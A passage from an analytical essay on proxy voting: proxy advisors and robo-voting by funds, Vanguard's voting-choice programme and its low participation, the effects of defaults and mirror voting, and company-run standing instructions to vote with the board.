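The researchers compared support for each type of proposal among three groups of fund families. The first had downloaded the company's proxy statement from the SEC's website before the meeting, which the researchers took as a sign of being informed. The second, the uninformed group, had neither downloaded the statement nor bought advice. The third had bought advice. Suppose 70% of the uninformed funds support a certain type of proposal, but only 50% of the informed funds do. If advised funds support it 60% of the time, the advice has moved their support halfway from the uninformed rate to the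 informed rate. If they support it 80% of the time, they would have done better without advice.

The data covered over six million votes by 155 fund families between 2004 and 2017. Glass Lewis's advice generally moved funds' votes in the same direction as being informed did, while ISS's advice moved them in the opposite direction more often than not.

Downloading a document is an imperfect sign of being informed. A fund can get the same information from the company's website or a data service, and one that downloads the document may not read it. The document also contains the board's own arguments, so the funds counted as informed might just have been exposed to management's case. Matsusaka and Shu found no link between downloading and supporting management in director elections or on management's own proposals, and only a small one on shareholder proposals. They also controlled for fixed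 differences between funds and between ballot items. These checks address many of the obvious objections, but funds still chose when to do research.

Matsusaka and Shu's explanation for ISS's result is more speculative, and they call their evidence for it suggestive. Funds that promise to invest responsibly care how they vote, and also gain if ISS's recommendations sway its less attentive clients. ISS might therefore have slanted its advice to attract such funds, knowing that its other clients mainly wanted the software.

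Even impartial advice can make collective decisions worse, as Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko showed in a theoretical model published in 2019. Each shareholder in the model can pay for its own research, buy the advisor's recommendation or vote without information. Shareholders who do their own research make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a vote, but those who buy the recommendation all make the same mistake when it is wrong.

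Suppose nine funds with equal votes must decide on a merger. Each would judge it correctly 65% of the time after doing its own research, while the advisor is right 75% of the time and costs less. Each fund improves its own vote by switching to the advisor. But if all nine switch, the majority is right only 75% of the time, compared with about 83% if they all do their own research and their mistakes are independent.

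The switch can also reinforce itself, because once five of the nine follow the advisor, they control the result and the other four can stop doing research without changing it. Selling advice has then crowded out research that would have made the vote more accurate. An advisor who was right 90% of the time would have improved the vote's accuracy.

Malenko and Malenko reach the same general conclusion, that an advisor makes votes more informative only if its information is good enough. If its information is poor, shareholders rely on it too much, so making advice cheaper, for example by reducing the advisor's market power, can do harm. If its information is very good, too few shareholders may use it, because the advisor can make more money by charging a price that puts some of them off.

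How much this matters depends on how much research the funds would do without advice. In Matsusaka and Shu's data, funds without an advisor had downloaded the proxy statement before only about 10% of their votes. They may have learned about the companies in other ways, but many were probably not doing much research. For those funds, following a decent recommendation is better than guessing. The danger is greater on contested votes, where more funds would otherwise have investigated for themselves.

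### Funds that write their own rules

Most of these studies compare a fund's votes with the advisor's benchmark recommendations, which many clients never receive. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024) used confidential records from Glass Lewis and found that about 80% of funds had their own voting policy. Such a fund might tell the advisor to oppose any director who sits on more than four boards. The advisor then applies that rule in its recommendations for every company in the fund's portfolio.

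These recommendations differed from the benchmark on over 20% of ballots, and more often when a ballot included an environmental, social or governance proposal. Custom policies are also common at ISS, whose general counsel said that about 86% of the shares it voted for clients in 2022 were linked to them. This is compatible with Matsusaka and Shu's finding that 35% of ISS's customers were robo-voters in 2021, because they counted fund families rather than shares, and most of the robo-voters were small. A custom policy can also lead to nearly the same votes as the benchmark.

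So a fund that follows the benchmark may not be doing so blindly, since it may have chosen the benchmark because it matches the fund's own views. Hu and colleagues also show that a fund can depart from the benchmark without anyone reading the proposal. The Glass Lewis records show whether a person submitted a fund's vote or the software did so automatically. When the software submitted the votes, funds without a custom policy mostly followed the benchmark, but funds with one often departed from it, on as many as half the votes for some kinds of proposal. Iliev and Lowry, among others, had treated departures from the benchmark as a sign that a fund was doing its own research.

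The share of votes submitted automatically is therefore a better measure of attention than the rate of agreement, but it is imperfect because a person can submit a batch of votes by hand without studying them.

By this measure, funds pay attention when it is most likely to matter. A given fund was much more likely to submit its votes by hand at a special meeting, in a contest for board seats, or when an advisor opposed management. Hu and colleagues found that funds with custom policies concentrated more of their manual votes on contentious meetings than other funds did. With a custom policy covering the routine items, the fund's staff have more time for the rest.

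But a custom policy can also replace attention. Within the same fund family, funds with a custom policy were less likely than the others to vote by hand. Firms seem to use custom policies partly so that a fund with unusual aims, such as strong environmental commitments, can vote differently without anyone researching each item.

This is considerably better than following the benchmark without reading it, because the fund has at least decided what it wants. Whether it is enough depends on how well the rules fit cases their writers didn't foresee. A limit on the number of boards a director may join is easy to apply, but a rule about mergers has to cover deals that differ in almost every respect. Someone who tells an AI agent in advance which kinds of action it may take has the same difficulty.

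### Regulators change course

The SEC's staff withdrew both 2004 letters in September 2018. Critics had blamed the letters for excessive reliance on proxy advisors, as Hunton Andrews Kurth noted in *Proxy Advisory Firm Guidance Withdrawn by the SEC* (2018). The following August, the SEC issued its *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019). According to Rose, the guidance suggested that managers check a sample of the votes the software had filled in before it submitted them, and review contested items more closely.

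In November 2019 the SEC considered a stronger measure that would have made advisors disable the filled-in votes on contested items, so that a manager would have to act before its shares were voted. It dropped the idea in 2020 because of the cost to managers and the pressure of deadlines, and instead advised managers to tell clients how far they relied on automatic voting.

None of this had much visible effect on how many funds followed an advisor. Matsusaka and Shu found that the proportion of robo-voters was about the same in 2021 as in 2013. Rose counted 24 institutions that stopped robo-voting in 2020 and 33 that started, 25 of which had changed their policies to match an advisor's guidelines. One of these, Segall Bryant & Hamill, rewrote its policy to explain in more detail that it delegated voting to ISS. That detail is useful to clients, but the firm's agreement with ISS also rose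 from 97.2% to 99.7%.

If the 2004 letters had been the main reason for robo-voting, withdrawing them should have reduced it. The withdrawal is an imperfect test, because the SEC's 2003 explanation, which also endorsed independent recommendations as a cure for conflicts of interest, remained in place. Still, the result fits the view that managers buy advice mainly because they have too many ballots to read and need software to submit their votes.

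The voting-advice business and its regulation have both changed further since late 2025. In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing benchmark recommendations and offer only customised advice. It has since developed this plan into a choice of four perspectives. Clients will have to choose a perspective, but they could do so once and never look at a ballot.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling regulators to review the rules and guidance on proxy advisors and to consider changing or scrapping them. The Justice Department later withdrew a 1987 letter saying it would not take antitrust action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. More competition might improve the advice, or it might only lower its price, which can make votes less accurate in Malenko and Malenko's model.

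In its guidance of December 2026, the SEC tries to reduce the demand for advice by disputing the belief that managers must vote. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule", as Almazora reports, and urged managers to consider cheaper alternatives. The SEC now wants managers of funds that only track an index to ask whether taking on voting authority fits the client's objectives. In a speech two days later, Atkins said that managers who use a proxy advisor remain responsible for the votes, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). He denied that the aim was to reduce the number of votes.

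The publicity overstates the legal change, because managers could already decline the authority to vote. A contract that gives a manager broad discretion and doesn't mention voting still implies that the manager will vote, so the parties must put any other arrangement in writing. The manager must also fully disclose that arrangement and get the client's informed consent.

For most savers, someone else will give that consent. The SEC treats a mutual fund itself as the manager's client, and the fund's board decides how much voting authority the manager has. The board can agree, without asking the fund's investors, that the manager will stop voting.

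## What happened when fund investors were offered a say

Fund managers rarely asked their investors how to vote until 2022 and 2023. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street then began letting more of their clients, including some individuals, choose a voting policy for their part of the shares a fund holds. About 22 million Vanguard investors can now make that choice, but fewer than one in 40 have done so.

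*The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces these programmes to political pressure. Legal scholars had warned that a few people at a few firms might come to control much of the economy, and Republicans objected when the firms backed environmental and social proposals. In 2022 senators introduced the INDEX Act, which would have made index fund managers follow their investors' voting instructions. The firms expanded their own programmes at about the same time. A firm that wants to answer such critics has to offer investors a choice, but it may not care much whether they use it.

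### From invitation to vote

The most published data comes from Vanguard's programme, Investor Choice. People who hold a fund through a Vanguard brokerage account find the option in their online account. During the pilot, people who held the same fund through another broker got an email or a postcard linking to a site run by Broadridge. Investors who receive their voting materials through the bulk services that institutions use got no invitation.

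The investor then chooses from a menu, which has offered five policies since 2025. She can pick Vanguard's own policy or have her part of the shares voted as each company's board recommends. Glass Lewis supplies an ESG policy, which gives weight to environmental, social and governance risks. Egan-Jones supplies a "wealth-focused" policy, which rejects environmental and social proposals unless they would make the company more valuable. The fifth option is mirror voting, which copies the other shareholders' votes. It replaced an option to leave the shares unvoted.

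An investor picks one voting policy to cover thousands of items instead of voting on each, and her choice carries over to other funds she holds when Vanguard adds them to the programme, according to Vanguard (2026). If she does nothing, Vanguard's staff cast her portion of the fund's votes under the policy that the fund's board has adopted, as if she had picked Vanguard's policy from the menu. In a workplace retirement plan, the plan's sponsor, usually the employer, can choose for all the members or let them choose for themselves.

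BlackRock and State Street also offer a menu and keep the votes of clients who don't respond. None of the three firms ran its programme as an experiment. Vanguard decided which funds to include and when, and investors had already decided which funds to hold and through which broker. Between 2023 and 2026 Vanguard also changed the list of funds, the menu and the sign-up process, often in the same year. The records therefore show how many people chose and what they chose, but not the effect of any one feature. To measure that, Vanguard would have had to send a simpler invitation, for example, to a random half of its investors.

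### How few took part

Brav, Li and colleagues studied eight Vanguard funds, worth about $268 billion, in the year to June 2025. Vanguard discloses how many shares each fund votes under each policy, and Vanguard's own policy governed the voting for 98.16% of the assets.

That figure combines investors who did nothing with investors who actively picked Vanguard's policy. To separate them, the researchers used another of Vanguard's disclosures. Among investors who made a choice, those who picked Vanguard's policy held 35% of the assets. If *P* is the proportion of all assets whose owners made a choice, then

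0.35*P* + (1 − *P*) = 0.9816

which makes *P* about 2.8%. This is a rate of participation by assets, so it doesn't say what proportion of people took part. It ranged from 1.1% in a fund that tracks 1,000 large companies to 5.1% in one designed to reduce its investors' tax bills.

About 1% of the assets therefore belonged to investors who actively chose the policy they would have had by default. Their choice could affect votes only if Vanguard later changed the default. Some of these investors may have liked being asked, and a retirement plan's sponsor might want a record that it had considered the matter. Another 0.7% of the assets were voted in line with company boards' recommendations, which Vanguard's own policy followed on about 99% of votes. That left only 1.1% under the other policies.

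Vanguard's own figures give a slightly higher rate. In its 2025 report on the programme, Vanguard (2025) counted nearly $9 billion of participating assets out of $264 billion, or 3.4%, but it counted them at the end of July, after the votes in the study. Its reports also give the number of people, from which one can work out a second rate:

| Year | Eligible investors | Investors who chose a policy | Rate |
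|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% |
| 2026 | 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% |

Many of the people in the second column never received the offer, so they could not have turned it down. By the end of 2024, Vanguard had invited somewhat more than a million of the about two million people who were eligible. The 40,000 who took part were nearly 4% of those invited.

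Investors who held their funds on Vanguard's own platform were much more likely to respond. In the 2024 pilot, nearly 5% of those invited chose a policy, compared with 1.7% of those who held their funds elsewhere. The difference was larger when measured by assets. In 2025, participating investors held about 9% of the eligible assets in Vanguard accounts, and Vanguard's totals imply that they held between 1% and 2% of the eligible assets elsewhere.

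Brav, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra steps off the platform, where investors had to notice a message and follow a link to an unfamiliar site. This explanation fits the evidence that retail shareholders vote less when a company stops sending them a form they can return. But people who open an account with Vanguard may also know the firm better or be more interested in investing, and there is no way to tell from the pilot how much of the gap that explains.

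Even 5% is well below the 11% of retail accounts that vote at an average company meeting, although one choice at Vanguard covers thousands of ballot items. Retail shareholders get more reminders, because a new ballot arrives for every meeting. A fund investor also loses less by staying silent, because a professional then votes for her, whereas a retail shareholder who ignores a ballot usually leaves her shares unvoted. Some of the silent investors may have read the menu and decided that Vanguard's judgement was good enough, but the records don't separate them from people who never opened the email.

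### What investors said they would do

Vanguard had reason to expect a better response. *Survey Highlights Strong Investor Interest in Proxy Voting Choice* (Galloway, 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 US investors that the polling firm Ipsos carried out for Vanguard in early 2025. In it, 57% said they would take part in a programme that let them influence how their fund manager votes, and only 8% said they definitely would not. The share who said they would take part rose to 66% for a programme offered through an employer's retirement plan.

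The survey and the programme covered different people. Ipsos counted anyone with a retirement account, a high-yield savings account or a certificate of deposit as an investor, so some respondents may have owned no funds. The fairest comparison is with people who qualified for the programme and received an invitation in a convenient place. Nearly 5% of them took part, less than a tenth of the proportion of respondents who told Ipsos they would.

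Another answer in the same survey suggests that people made these promises lightly. Of the respondents, 86% said they might consider switching to a different investment firm to influence its votes, which is more than the share who expected to use a say if they were given one. Saying yes to a pollster is quick and commits nobody to anything. The question also raised a subject that was new to most respondents, since only 47% knew that fund managers vote on their investors' behalf. An investor at home, by contrast, has to notice the invitation, work out what it means and respond before she forgets.

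The 66% deserves particular caution. Brav, Li and colleagues cite it as a sign that participation "could be robust", but their own data on what people did are better evidence. When an employer joins the programme and picks a policy for the whole plan, its employees have nothing to do, so even if every plan joined, that would be weak evidence of employees' interest. An AI developer that asks users whether they want a say in how its models behave should expect a similar gap between their answers and the eventual turnout.

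### Half a million participants

In September 2026, Vanguard (2026) announced that the number of investors participating in its programme had risen in a year from 82,000 to 507,000, and their assets from $9 billion to $151 billion. John Galloway, who runs the firm's investor engagement, said this demonstrated "strong demand". But the number of eligible investors had grown almost as fast, from 4 million in the 2025 season to about 22 million, after Vanguard added 17 funds in early 2026, including its $1.5 trillion S&P 500 fund.

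If people had signed up at the same rate as in 2025, about 450,000 of the 22 million eligible investors would have taken part, so wider eligibility is enough to account for nearly nine-tenths of the increase. The same is true of assets: participating assets grew about seventeenfold, but eligible assets grew about fifteenfold, to some $4 trillion, so the participation rate by assets rose only from 3.4% to 3.8%.

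Segal (2026), in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*, reports that eligible assets rose from around $1 trillion to $4 trillion. The $9 billion from 2025 should not be divided by that $1 trillion, because Vanguard counted it just before adding the four large funds that brought the total to $1 trillion. Dividing it that way makes the improvement look much greater than it was, as if the rate had quadrupled from under 1% to nearly 4%.

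Vanguard also made signing up easier. Its clients can choose a policy in its mobile app, and since March 2026 people who hold its funds at other brokers have been able to do so through ProxyVote.com, a site where many shareholders already vote. In April it added a voice command for Amazon's Alexa that fetches an enrolment link. These changes may have helped, but the rate for all eligible investors rose by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The newcomers may have masked a larger effect, because many of them had only a few months to respond and may have been less interested to begin with.

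Retirement plans also make the growth harder to interpret. In February, Vanguard said that the growth so far that year had come particularly from "plan sponsors and state education savings plans". Sponsors representing over 100,000 plan members had enrolled in 2025, Vanguard reported at the time, and by September 2026 nearly 80 sponsors represented more than a million. Vanguard's count of 507,000 participants must therefore exclude at least about half of these members. Vanguard did not say in its announcement whether the $151 billion includes their plans' assets. If it does, some of the growth in assets came from employers deciding about their employees' savings.

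The policies that investors chose in 2026 are some evidence of this. The option to follow company boards' recommendations attracted 38% of participating assets, up from 24% a year earlier. Brav, Li and colleagues had already raised the suspicion, which they call cynical, that this option is popular partly because companies choose it for their own retirement plans. Executives who run a plan may well like a policy of voting with boards. But the increase could also have come from investors in the newly eligible funds having different preferences from earlier participants, and Vanguard's totals don't show which explanation is right.

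The reported asset totals will probably jump again. *Vanguard expands shareholder voting service* (Sebastian, 2026) reports that Vanguard added four more funds in November 2026 and intends to include all its US share index funds in 2027, which would bring eligible assets to about $8 trillion. Investors have already picked voting policies for $120 billion in funds due to join. That and the existing $151 billion would make up 3.4% of the new total, so participating assets could grow by 80% while the participation rate fell slightly.

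### Institutions use the choice more

At BlackRock, clients with $812 billion of the $3.65 trillion in eligible index funds and accounts take part. That is 22% by assets, about six times Vanguard's rate. State Street's programme covers $1.9 trillion, or 81% of its share index assets, but this figure includes all clients who could choose, whether or not they did.

BlackRock's clients are mostly institutions, such as pension funds, while Vanguard mainly serves individuals. An institution has staff and a larger stake than an individual, and it may also have its own voting policy, which some BlackRock clients can apply instead of choosing one from the menu. BlackRock opened its programme to institutions in January 2022 and began a retail pilot only in 2024.

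The comparison has weaknesses. A rate by assets can be high because a few very large clients take part. Institutions with separate accounts, whose shares BlackRock does not pool with other clients', could direct their own votes long before these programmes existed. Suren Gomtsian and Tom Gosling, who study pass-through voting in the UK, call this an "at least theoretical" ability. Some of the $812 billion may belong to clients who had always voted this way. And clients with nearly four-fifths of the eligible assets, many of them professional investors, still leave the voting to BlackRock. They may trust its judgement, or the benefit of choosing may be too small even for them.

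### Whether the menus fit investors' views

A policy chosen once is useful only if it keeps producing the votes the investor would have wanted. Brav, Li and colleagues compared the policies on Vanguard's menu across about 12,800 ballot items. The board-aligned policy differed from Vanguard's own on 1.1% of items, the Egan-Jones policy on 4.7% and the Glass Lewis ESG policy on 28.3%.

Many of the ESG policy's differences from Glass Lewis's standard advice had little to do with the environment or society. Under the policy, votes went against keeping the company's auditor in 44% of cases, because its rule is to reject any auditor that has served for 20 years or more. An investor who picked it out of concern about climate change was also voting, probably without knowing it, to replace the auditors of hundreds of companies. Reading the published guidelines would not have told her everything. The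 policy departed from the standard advice on 1,014 votes for directors, and the researchers could match only 664 of these with a reason in the guidelines.

The Egan-Jones policy is hard to predict in a different way. It opposed about a quarter of pay packages, though someone might expect a "wealth-focused" policy to leave executives' pay alone. Egan-Jones decides these votes with a private model, so investors can't look up the rule. The researchers found that the policy was 11 percentage points more likely to oppose a pay package when the chief executive had above-median excess pay, meaning pay not explained by the company's size, industry and performance. That seems a reasonable way to protect shareholders' wealth, and many investors who chose the policy might approve if they knew.

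On other subjects, the menu offers less choice than it seems to. On nearly all of the 49 environmental proposals, Vanguard's policy, the board-aligned policy and the Egan-Jones policy led to the same vote. The ESG policy led to the opposite vote on about two-thirds. Investors who wanted to support only a few of the strongest environmental proposals had no suitable policy to choose. Glass Lewis's standard policy would have come closer, since it differed from Vanguard's on about 9% of the environmental proposals it covered, but Vanguard does not offer it.

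BlackRock offers institutions 16 voting policies written by outside firms and offers individuals seven, including versions for Catholic investors. A longer list can suit more people, but it takes longer to read, and few investors will make the effort. The firms that write the policies have little incentive to improve them, because they typically earn a fixed fee however many investors choose their policy.

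Investors' choices have shifted a good deal since the programme began. Vanguard reports them as shares of participating assets:

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's own | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Company board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Not voting (to 2024) or mirror voting | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 1% |

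The ESG policy's share fell from 45% to 12%. Vanguard thinks this is more likely because the programme now reaches different people than because investors changed their minds. One of the first three funds was an ESG fund, whose investors had already shown that they favoured ESG. Segal notes that within that fund, the ESG policy's share rose from 73% in 2023 to 78% in 2026.

Because the table weights choices by assets, it also reflects the views of rich investors more than those of typical ones. Among Vanguard's brokerage clients in 2025, participants with less than $100,000 at the firm put 40% of their assets under the ESG policy and 8% under the Egan-Jones policy. Those with more than $5 million put 13% under the ESG policy and 30% under the Egan-Jones policy. In 2026, 39% of investors under 30 picked the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80, and 25% of women picked it, compared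 with 15% of men.

The benefit of passing votes to investors depends partly on why they would vote differently from the fund manager. Brav, Li and colleagues summarise Malenko and Malenko's theory of voting choice. If investors want different things, choice lets the votes reflect those differences. But a fund manager may know more than its investors about what would help a company, and that knowledge goes unused when investors direct the votes. Brav, Li and colleagues doubt that individuals in a fund often know more than its manager, so they judge the programmes by how closely the votes match investors' preferences. By that standard, a policy has a serious defect if it casts hundreds of votes that its own guidelines don't explain.

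### If every investor chose

At current participation rates, voting choice hardly ever affects a result. Brav, Li and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if everyone took part. They looked at the 132 votes in the 2025 season in which support fell between 40% and 60%. They assumed that Vanguard had opened all its index funds to the programme and that every investor had picked a policy, in the same proportions as the pilot's participants.

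At CoStar, a property data company, for example, executive pay won approval with 53.8% of the vote. Vanguard's funds held 17.6% of the votes cast and supported the pay. The Egan-Jones and ESG policies, which together had attracted 41% of participating assets, opposed it. If 41% of Vanguard's votes had been cast against the pay, support would have fallen by just over seven points, to 46.5%, and the pay package would have lost. At the actual participation rate of 2.8%, support would have fallen by only 0.2 points.

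Of the 132 results, 14 would have flipped. Six management proposals that passed would have failed, five of them on executive pay. Two directors who fell short of a majority would have won one, and six shareholder proposals that failed would have passed, most of them to make it easier for shareholders to call a special meeting. The practical effect would have been smaller than the count suggests, since votes on pay and many shareholder proposals are only advisory.

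The estimate for 2024 showed the opposite effect. Vanguard had supported two shareholder proposals at Tesla that management opposed. One would have let shareholders decide more matters by simple majority, and the other would have put every director up for election each year. Both passed with about 53%, but the researchers estimated that both would have narrowly failed if all of Vanguard's investors had chosen. Choice splits Vanguard's block of votes, which weakens whichever side Vanguard supports, whether management or its critics.

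The Tesla result is sensitive to the assumption that 36% of Vanguard's votes would have gone to management or been withheld. In Vanguard's published figures for 2024, however, those two choices accounted for 32% of participating assets. With 32%, the proposal on annual elections would still have passed, and the other proposal would have ended at almost exactly 50%.

Brav, Li and colleagues say that Vanguard's plans will bring about full participation within a few years. But Vanguard has promised only to make everyone eligible, and no evidence so far suggests that more than a few per cent will respond. The assumption that everyone else would choose as the volunteers do is also doubtful, because people who volunteer for such a programme probably have stronger views than those who ignore it. If Vanguard required the other 97% to choose, many might settle for its own policy, and far fewer votes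 would flip.

The proportions are unstable even among volunteers. If investors' 2025 choices were replaced with those they made in 2026, at least three of the 14 results (Akamai, Align Technology and Eversource) would have stayed as they were.

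## Who decides for the silent: defaults and standing instructions

A default determines what happens to a person's vote or input when she does nothing. Vanguard's policy for investors who make no choice is one example. When few people respond, the choice of default can affect the result more than all the responses together.

### Why people stay with the default

The best-known field evidence comes from a 2001 study by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of a large US company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. These employees could opt out, and earlier recruits could have opted in. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports that 86% of new employees took part when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when it was not. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the company's preset contribution rate and investment fund, a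 combination few earlier recruits had picked.

Effort is the simplest explanation for why people stay with a default. Leaving takes a form or a few clicks and staying takes nothing, so people with weak preferences stay. But people also fail to join pension plans that are worth far more to them than an hour of paperwork, and procrastination helps to explain why. Suppose joining the plan is worth $1 a day to an employee, and the form takes an hour that she values at $30. Joining would make up for that hour in a month. But if she feels today's trouble in full and tomorrow's at only 90% of its size, waiting a day seems to save her $3 and costs her only $1. So she waits, fully intending to fill in the form tomorrow, when she will face the same choice.

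People may also take a default as advice. An employee might assume her employer preset the plan because it suits most of the staff, and a shareholder might think the same of a box the company has already ticked. Psychologists call this endorsement. They also describe an endowment effect, in which people see the preset option as something they already have and would lose by switching.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out arrangement, in which people got something unless they refused it, with an opt-in one, in which they had to ask for it. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, that came to about 27 percentage points.

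The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 sets, not statistically significant in ten, and negative in two, where the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults worked better when they carried an endorsement or felt like the status quo. Ease did not help explain the differences, perhaps because nearly every default saves effort. White adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies, so 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular ballot or chatbot setting.

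Defaults can also mislead people about what others want. White describes an experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, in which 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when the default was no, 82% when it was yes, and 79% when there was no default. Anyone who saw only the 42% would have concluded that most people objected to donating.

### Five ways to treat silence

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its management puts a proposal to the vote. Owners of 30 shares vote, 18 against management and 12 with it, and owners of the other 70 stay silent. The result depends on what the rules do with those 70:

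| Treatment of the 70 silent shares | With management | Against | Result for management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 12 | 18 | Loses, with 40% |
| Voted by the intermediary | 82 or 12 | 18 or 88 | Wins or loses, as the intermediary decides |
| Voted with management | 82 | 18 | Wins, with 82% |
| Mirrored | 40 | 60 | Loses, with 40% |
| Voted by standing instruction (10 shares follow the board, 60 not counted) | 22 | 18 | Wins, with 55% |

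Silent shares can still affect the outcome when they are left out of the vote count. If the quorum is half of all shares, as is common, a meeting with 30 shares present can't do business, so management's opponents don't win. Some decisions, including many mergers, need a majority of all existing shares, so staying silent has the same effect as voting no. Even 30 votes in favour and none against would not be enough.

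If the owners of 70 out of 100 shares give no instructions and one intermediary votes all 70 the same way, the other 30 votes can't change the outcome. Stock exchange rules let brokers vote for clients who send no instructions, but only on routine matters such as confirming the auditor. Fund managers with voting authority can vote for silent clients on any matter. There is also precedent for voting silent shares with management. If a shareholder signs a proxy card but marks none of the boxes, the company can vote her shares as the board recommends, provided the card states this.

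Mirroring divides the 70 silent shares in the same proportions as the 30 active ones, so 42 go against management and 28 with it. The percentages are the same as if the silent shares were left out, but all 100 shares are now present, which solves the quorum problem. Mirroring can also reverse a result. Suppose a merger needs 51 votes and the active shareholders favour it by 18 votes to 12. It fails if the silent shares are left out, but passes with 60 votes if the company mirrors them.

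Standing instructions represent only the people who gave them, and the result depends on which instructions those people could choose. In the table, owners of 10 silent shares have told the company to follow the board, and management wins. Seven such shares would have been enough. If the owners had been offered a choice of policies and their 10 shares had split evenly, management would have lost by 23 to 17.

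### Mirror voting and the quorum

Mirror voting lets an index fund manager avoid taking sides in a dispute between shareholders without leaving the meeting short of votes. The SEC accepts it, but investors in Vanguard's programme have chosen it for very little of their money.

Mirror voting represents the silent investors well only if they would have voted like the shareholders who did vote. The retail records give reason to doubt this, since owners of smaller accounts voted less and favoured environmental proposals more. An index fund that mirrors votes is mostly copying institutions, because they cast most of the votes. The fund's investors may want something different, but mirroring at least keeps the manager's own opinion out of the result.

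A manager could also do nothing. Almazora reports that the SEC cited a September 2026 working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, which estimated that roughly 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds didn't take part. The retail records covered about 6,000 US meetings a year, so at that rate about 180 a year would lack a quorum. Funds can avoid this by voting "abstain". But at companies that require a majority of the shares present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

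### A standing instruction to follow the board

Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla have all obtained clearance for a company-run version of the standing instruction. The general idea is much older. The SEC asked for views on "client directed voting" in 2010, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*. In 2017 Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Standing Voting Instructions* that retail investors should be able to give them through intermediaries, much as institutions do. Under Fisch's proposal, the investor would choose the instruction.

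The main legal obstacle was federal Rule 14a-4, under which a proxy may not give authority to vote at more than one meeting, or at any annual meeting after the next one. In September 2025 the SEC's staff sent Exxon a no-action letter, meaning they would not recommend enforcement if the company did what it had described. Such a letter doesn't change the rule or bind a court. Goldman received one on 28 September 2026 and Tesla the next day. Hunter reports that the Tesla letter also covers any other company that runs its programme the same way.

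An Exxon shareholder can leave a standing instruction to vote her shares as the board recommends, which is the only instruction on offer. She enrols on a website run by Broadridge, which uses her email address to find the accounts where she holds Exxon shares. According to ExxonMobil's *One share, One vote*, the instruction can cover every vote, or every vote except contested board elections and any mergers, acquisitions or divestitures that need shareholders' approval. Enrolling is free, and she can cancel at any time.

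Exxon submits an enrolled shareholder's votes once it has filed its final proxy statement. She still receives the voting materials, and any vote she casts herself replaces the automatic one. Exxon reminds her each year that she is enrolled. If her standing instruction covers all matters, the company also reminds her before a contested election or a major deal, according to JD Supra's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program*.

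Goldman intends to promote its programme to current employees and former partners, who own more than 7.6% of its shares. Employees might feel pressure to enrol, so SEC staff relied on several assurances from the bank, which the SEC lists in *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026). Goldman promised that it would not suggest that a job or partnership depends on enrolling, that enrolment would not affect pay or promotion, and that it would take measures to prevent misuse of information about which employees have enrolled.

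Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, describes how Tesla's plan provides for "hubs" run by brokers, where an investor could join every participating company's programme at once. Lambert adds that Tesla will cast the votes before shareholders receive the proxy statement. If Tesla asked shareholders to approve a merger with SpaceX, another company run by its chief executive, Elon Musk, Tesla would vote the shares of everyone who had chosen the wider option in line with the board's position, unless those shareholders intervened.

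These programmes therefore combine both kinds of default. Until a shareholder opts in, her silence normally leaves her shares unvoted. After she enrols, her silence counts as support for the board at every meeting until she opts out. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns in *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* that many people who give a standing instruction may stop following the company's affairs and not know what is on the agenda. The reminders are meant to prevent this, but they arrive by the same channels as the ballots that most retail shareholders ignore.

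### More votes, but only for one side

The companies argue for standing instructions by pointing to low turnout among retail shareholders. These shareholders own almost 40% of Exxon but voted only a quarter of their shares at the meeting before the programme began, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC staff authorizes use of standing voting instructions by retail shareholders* (2025), so retail shares amounting to about 30% of the company went unvoted. Exxon also said that 90% of retail investors had supported the board's recommendations over five years. It tells shareholders that big institutions have teams to read proposals, while people with jobs and families do not, and that enrolling ensures their voice "will always be heard".

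The programme works well for investors who trust the board and don't want to read the proposals, but it offers nothing to equally busy investors who distrust the board. Suppose that of every 100 silent shareholders, 60 would support the board and 40 would oppose it, and that a tenth of each group would sign a standing instruction that matched their view. A programme with both options would add six votes for the board and four against, while one with only the board's option would add six for and none against. If the split were 90 to 10, as Exxon's figure suggests, the one-sided programme would leave out only one of the ten votes that a two-option programme would add. The distortion is therefore small on routine items and largest on contested ones, where it might decide the result.

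Even loyal voters sometimes disagree with a board on a particular item. An enrolled shareholder who disagrees must notice the item and override her standing instruction, which takes about as much effort as voting without the programme.

Hunter reports that James McRitchie, an activist investor, calls the approved design "blatantly one-sided". McRitchie would let people base standing instructions on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay, which is closer to what Fisch had in mind. On 8 October 2026 the SEC's staff said that companies may, with certain caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, but need not offer any alternative to following the board. Companies are unlikely to choose to offer an option that would produce more votes against themselves.

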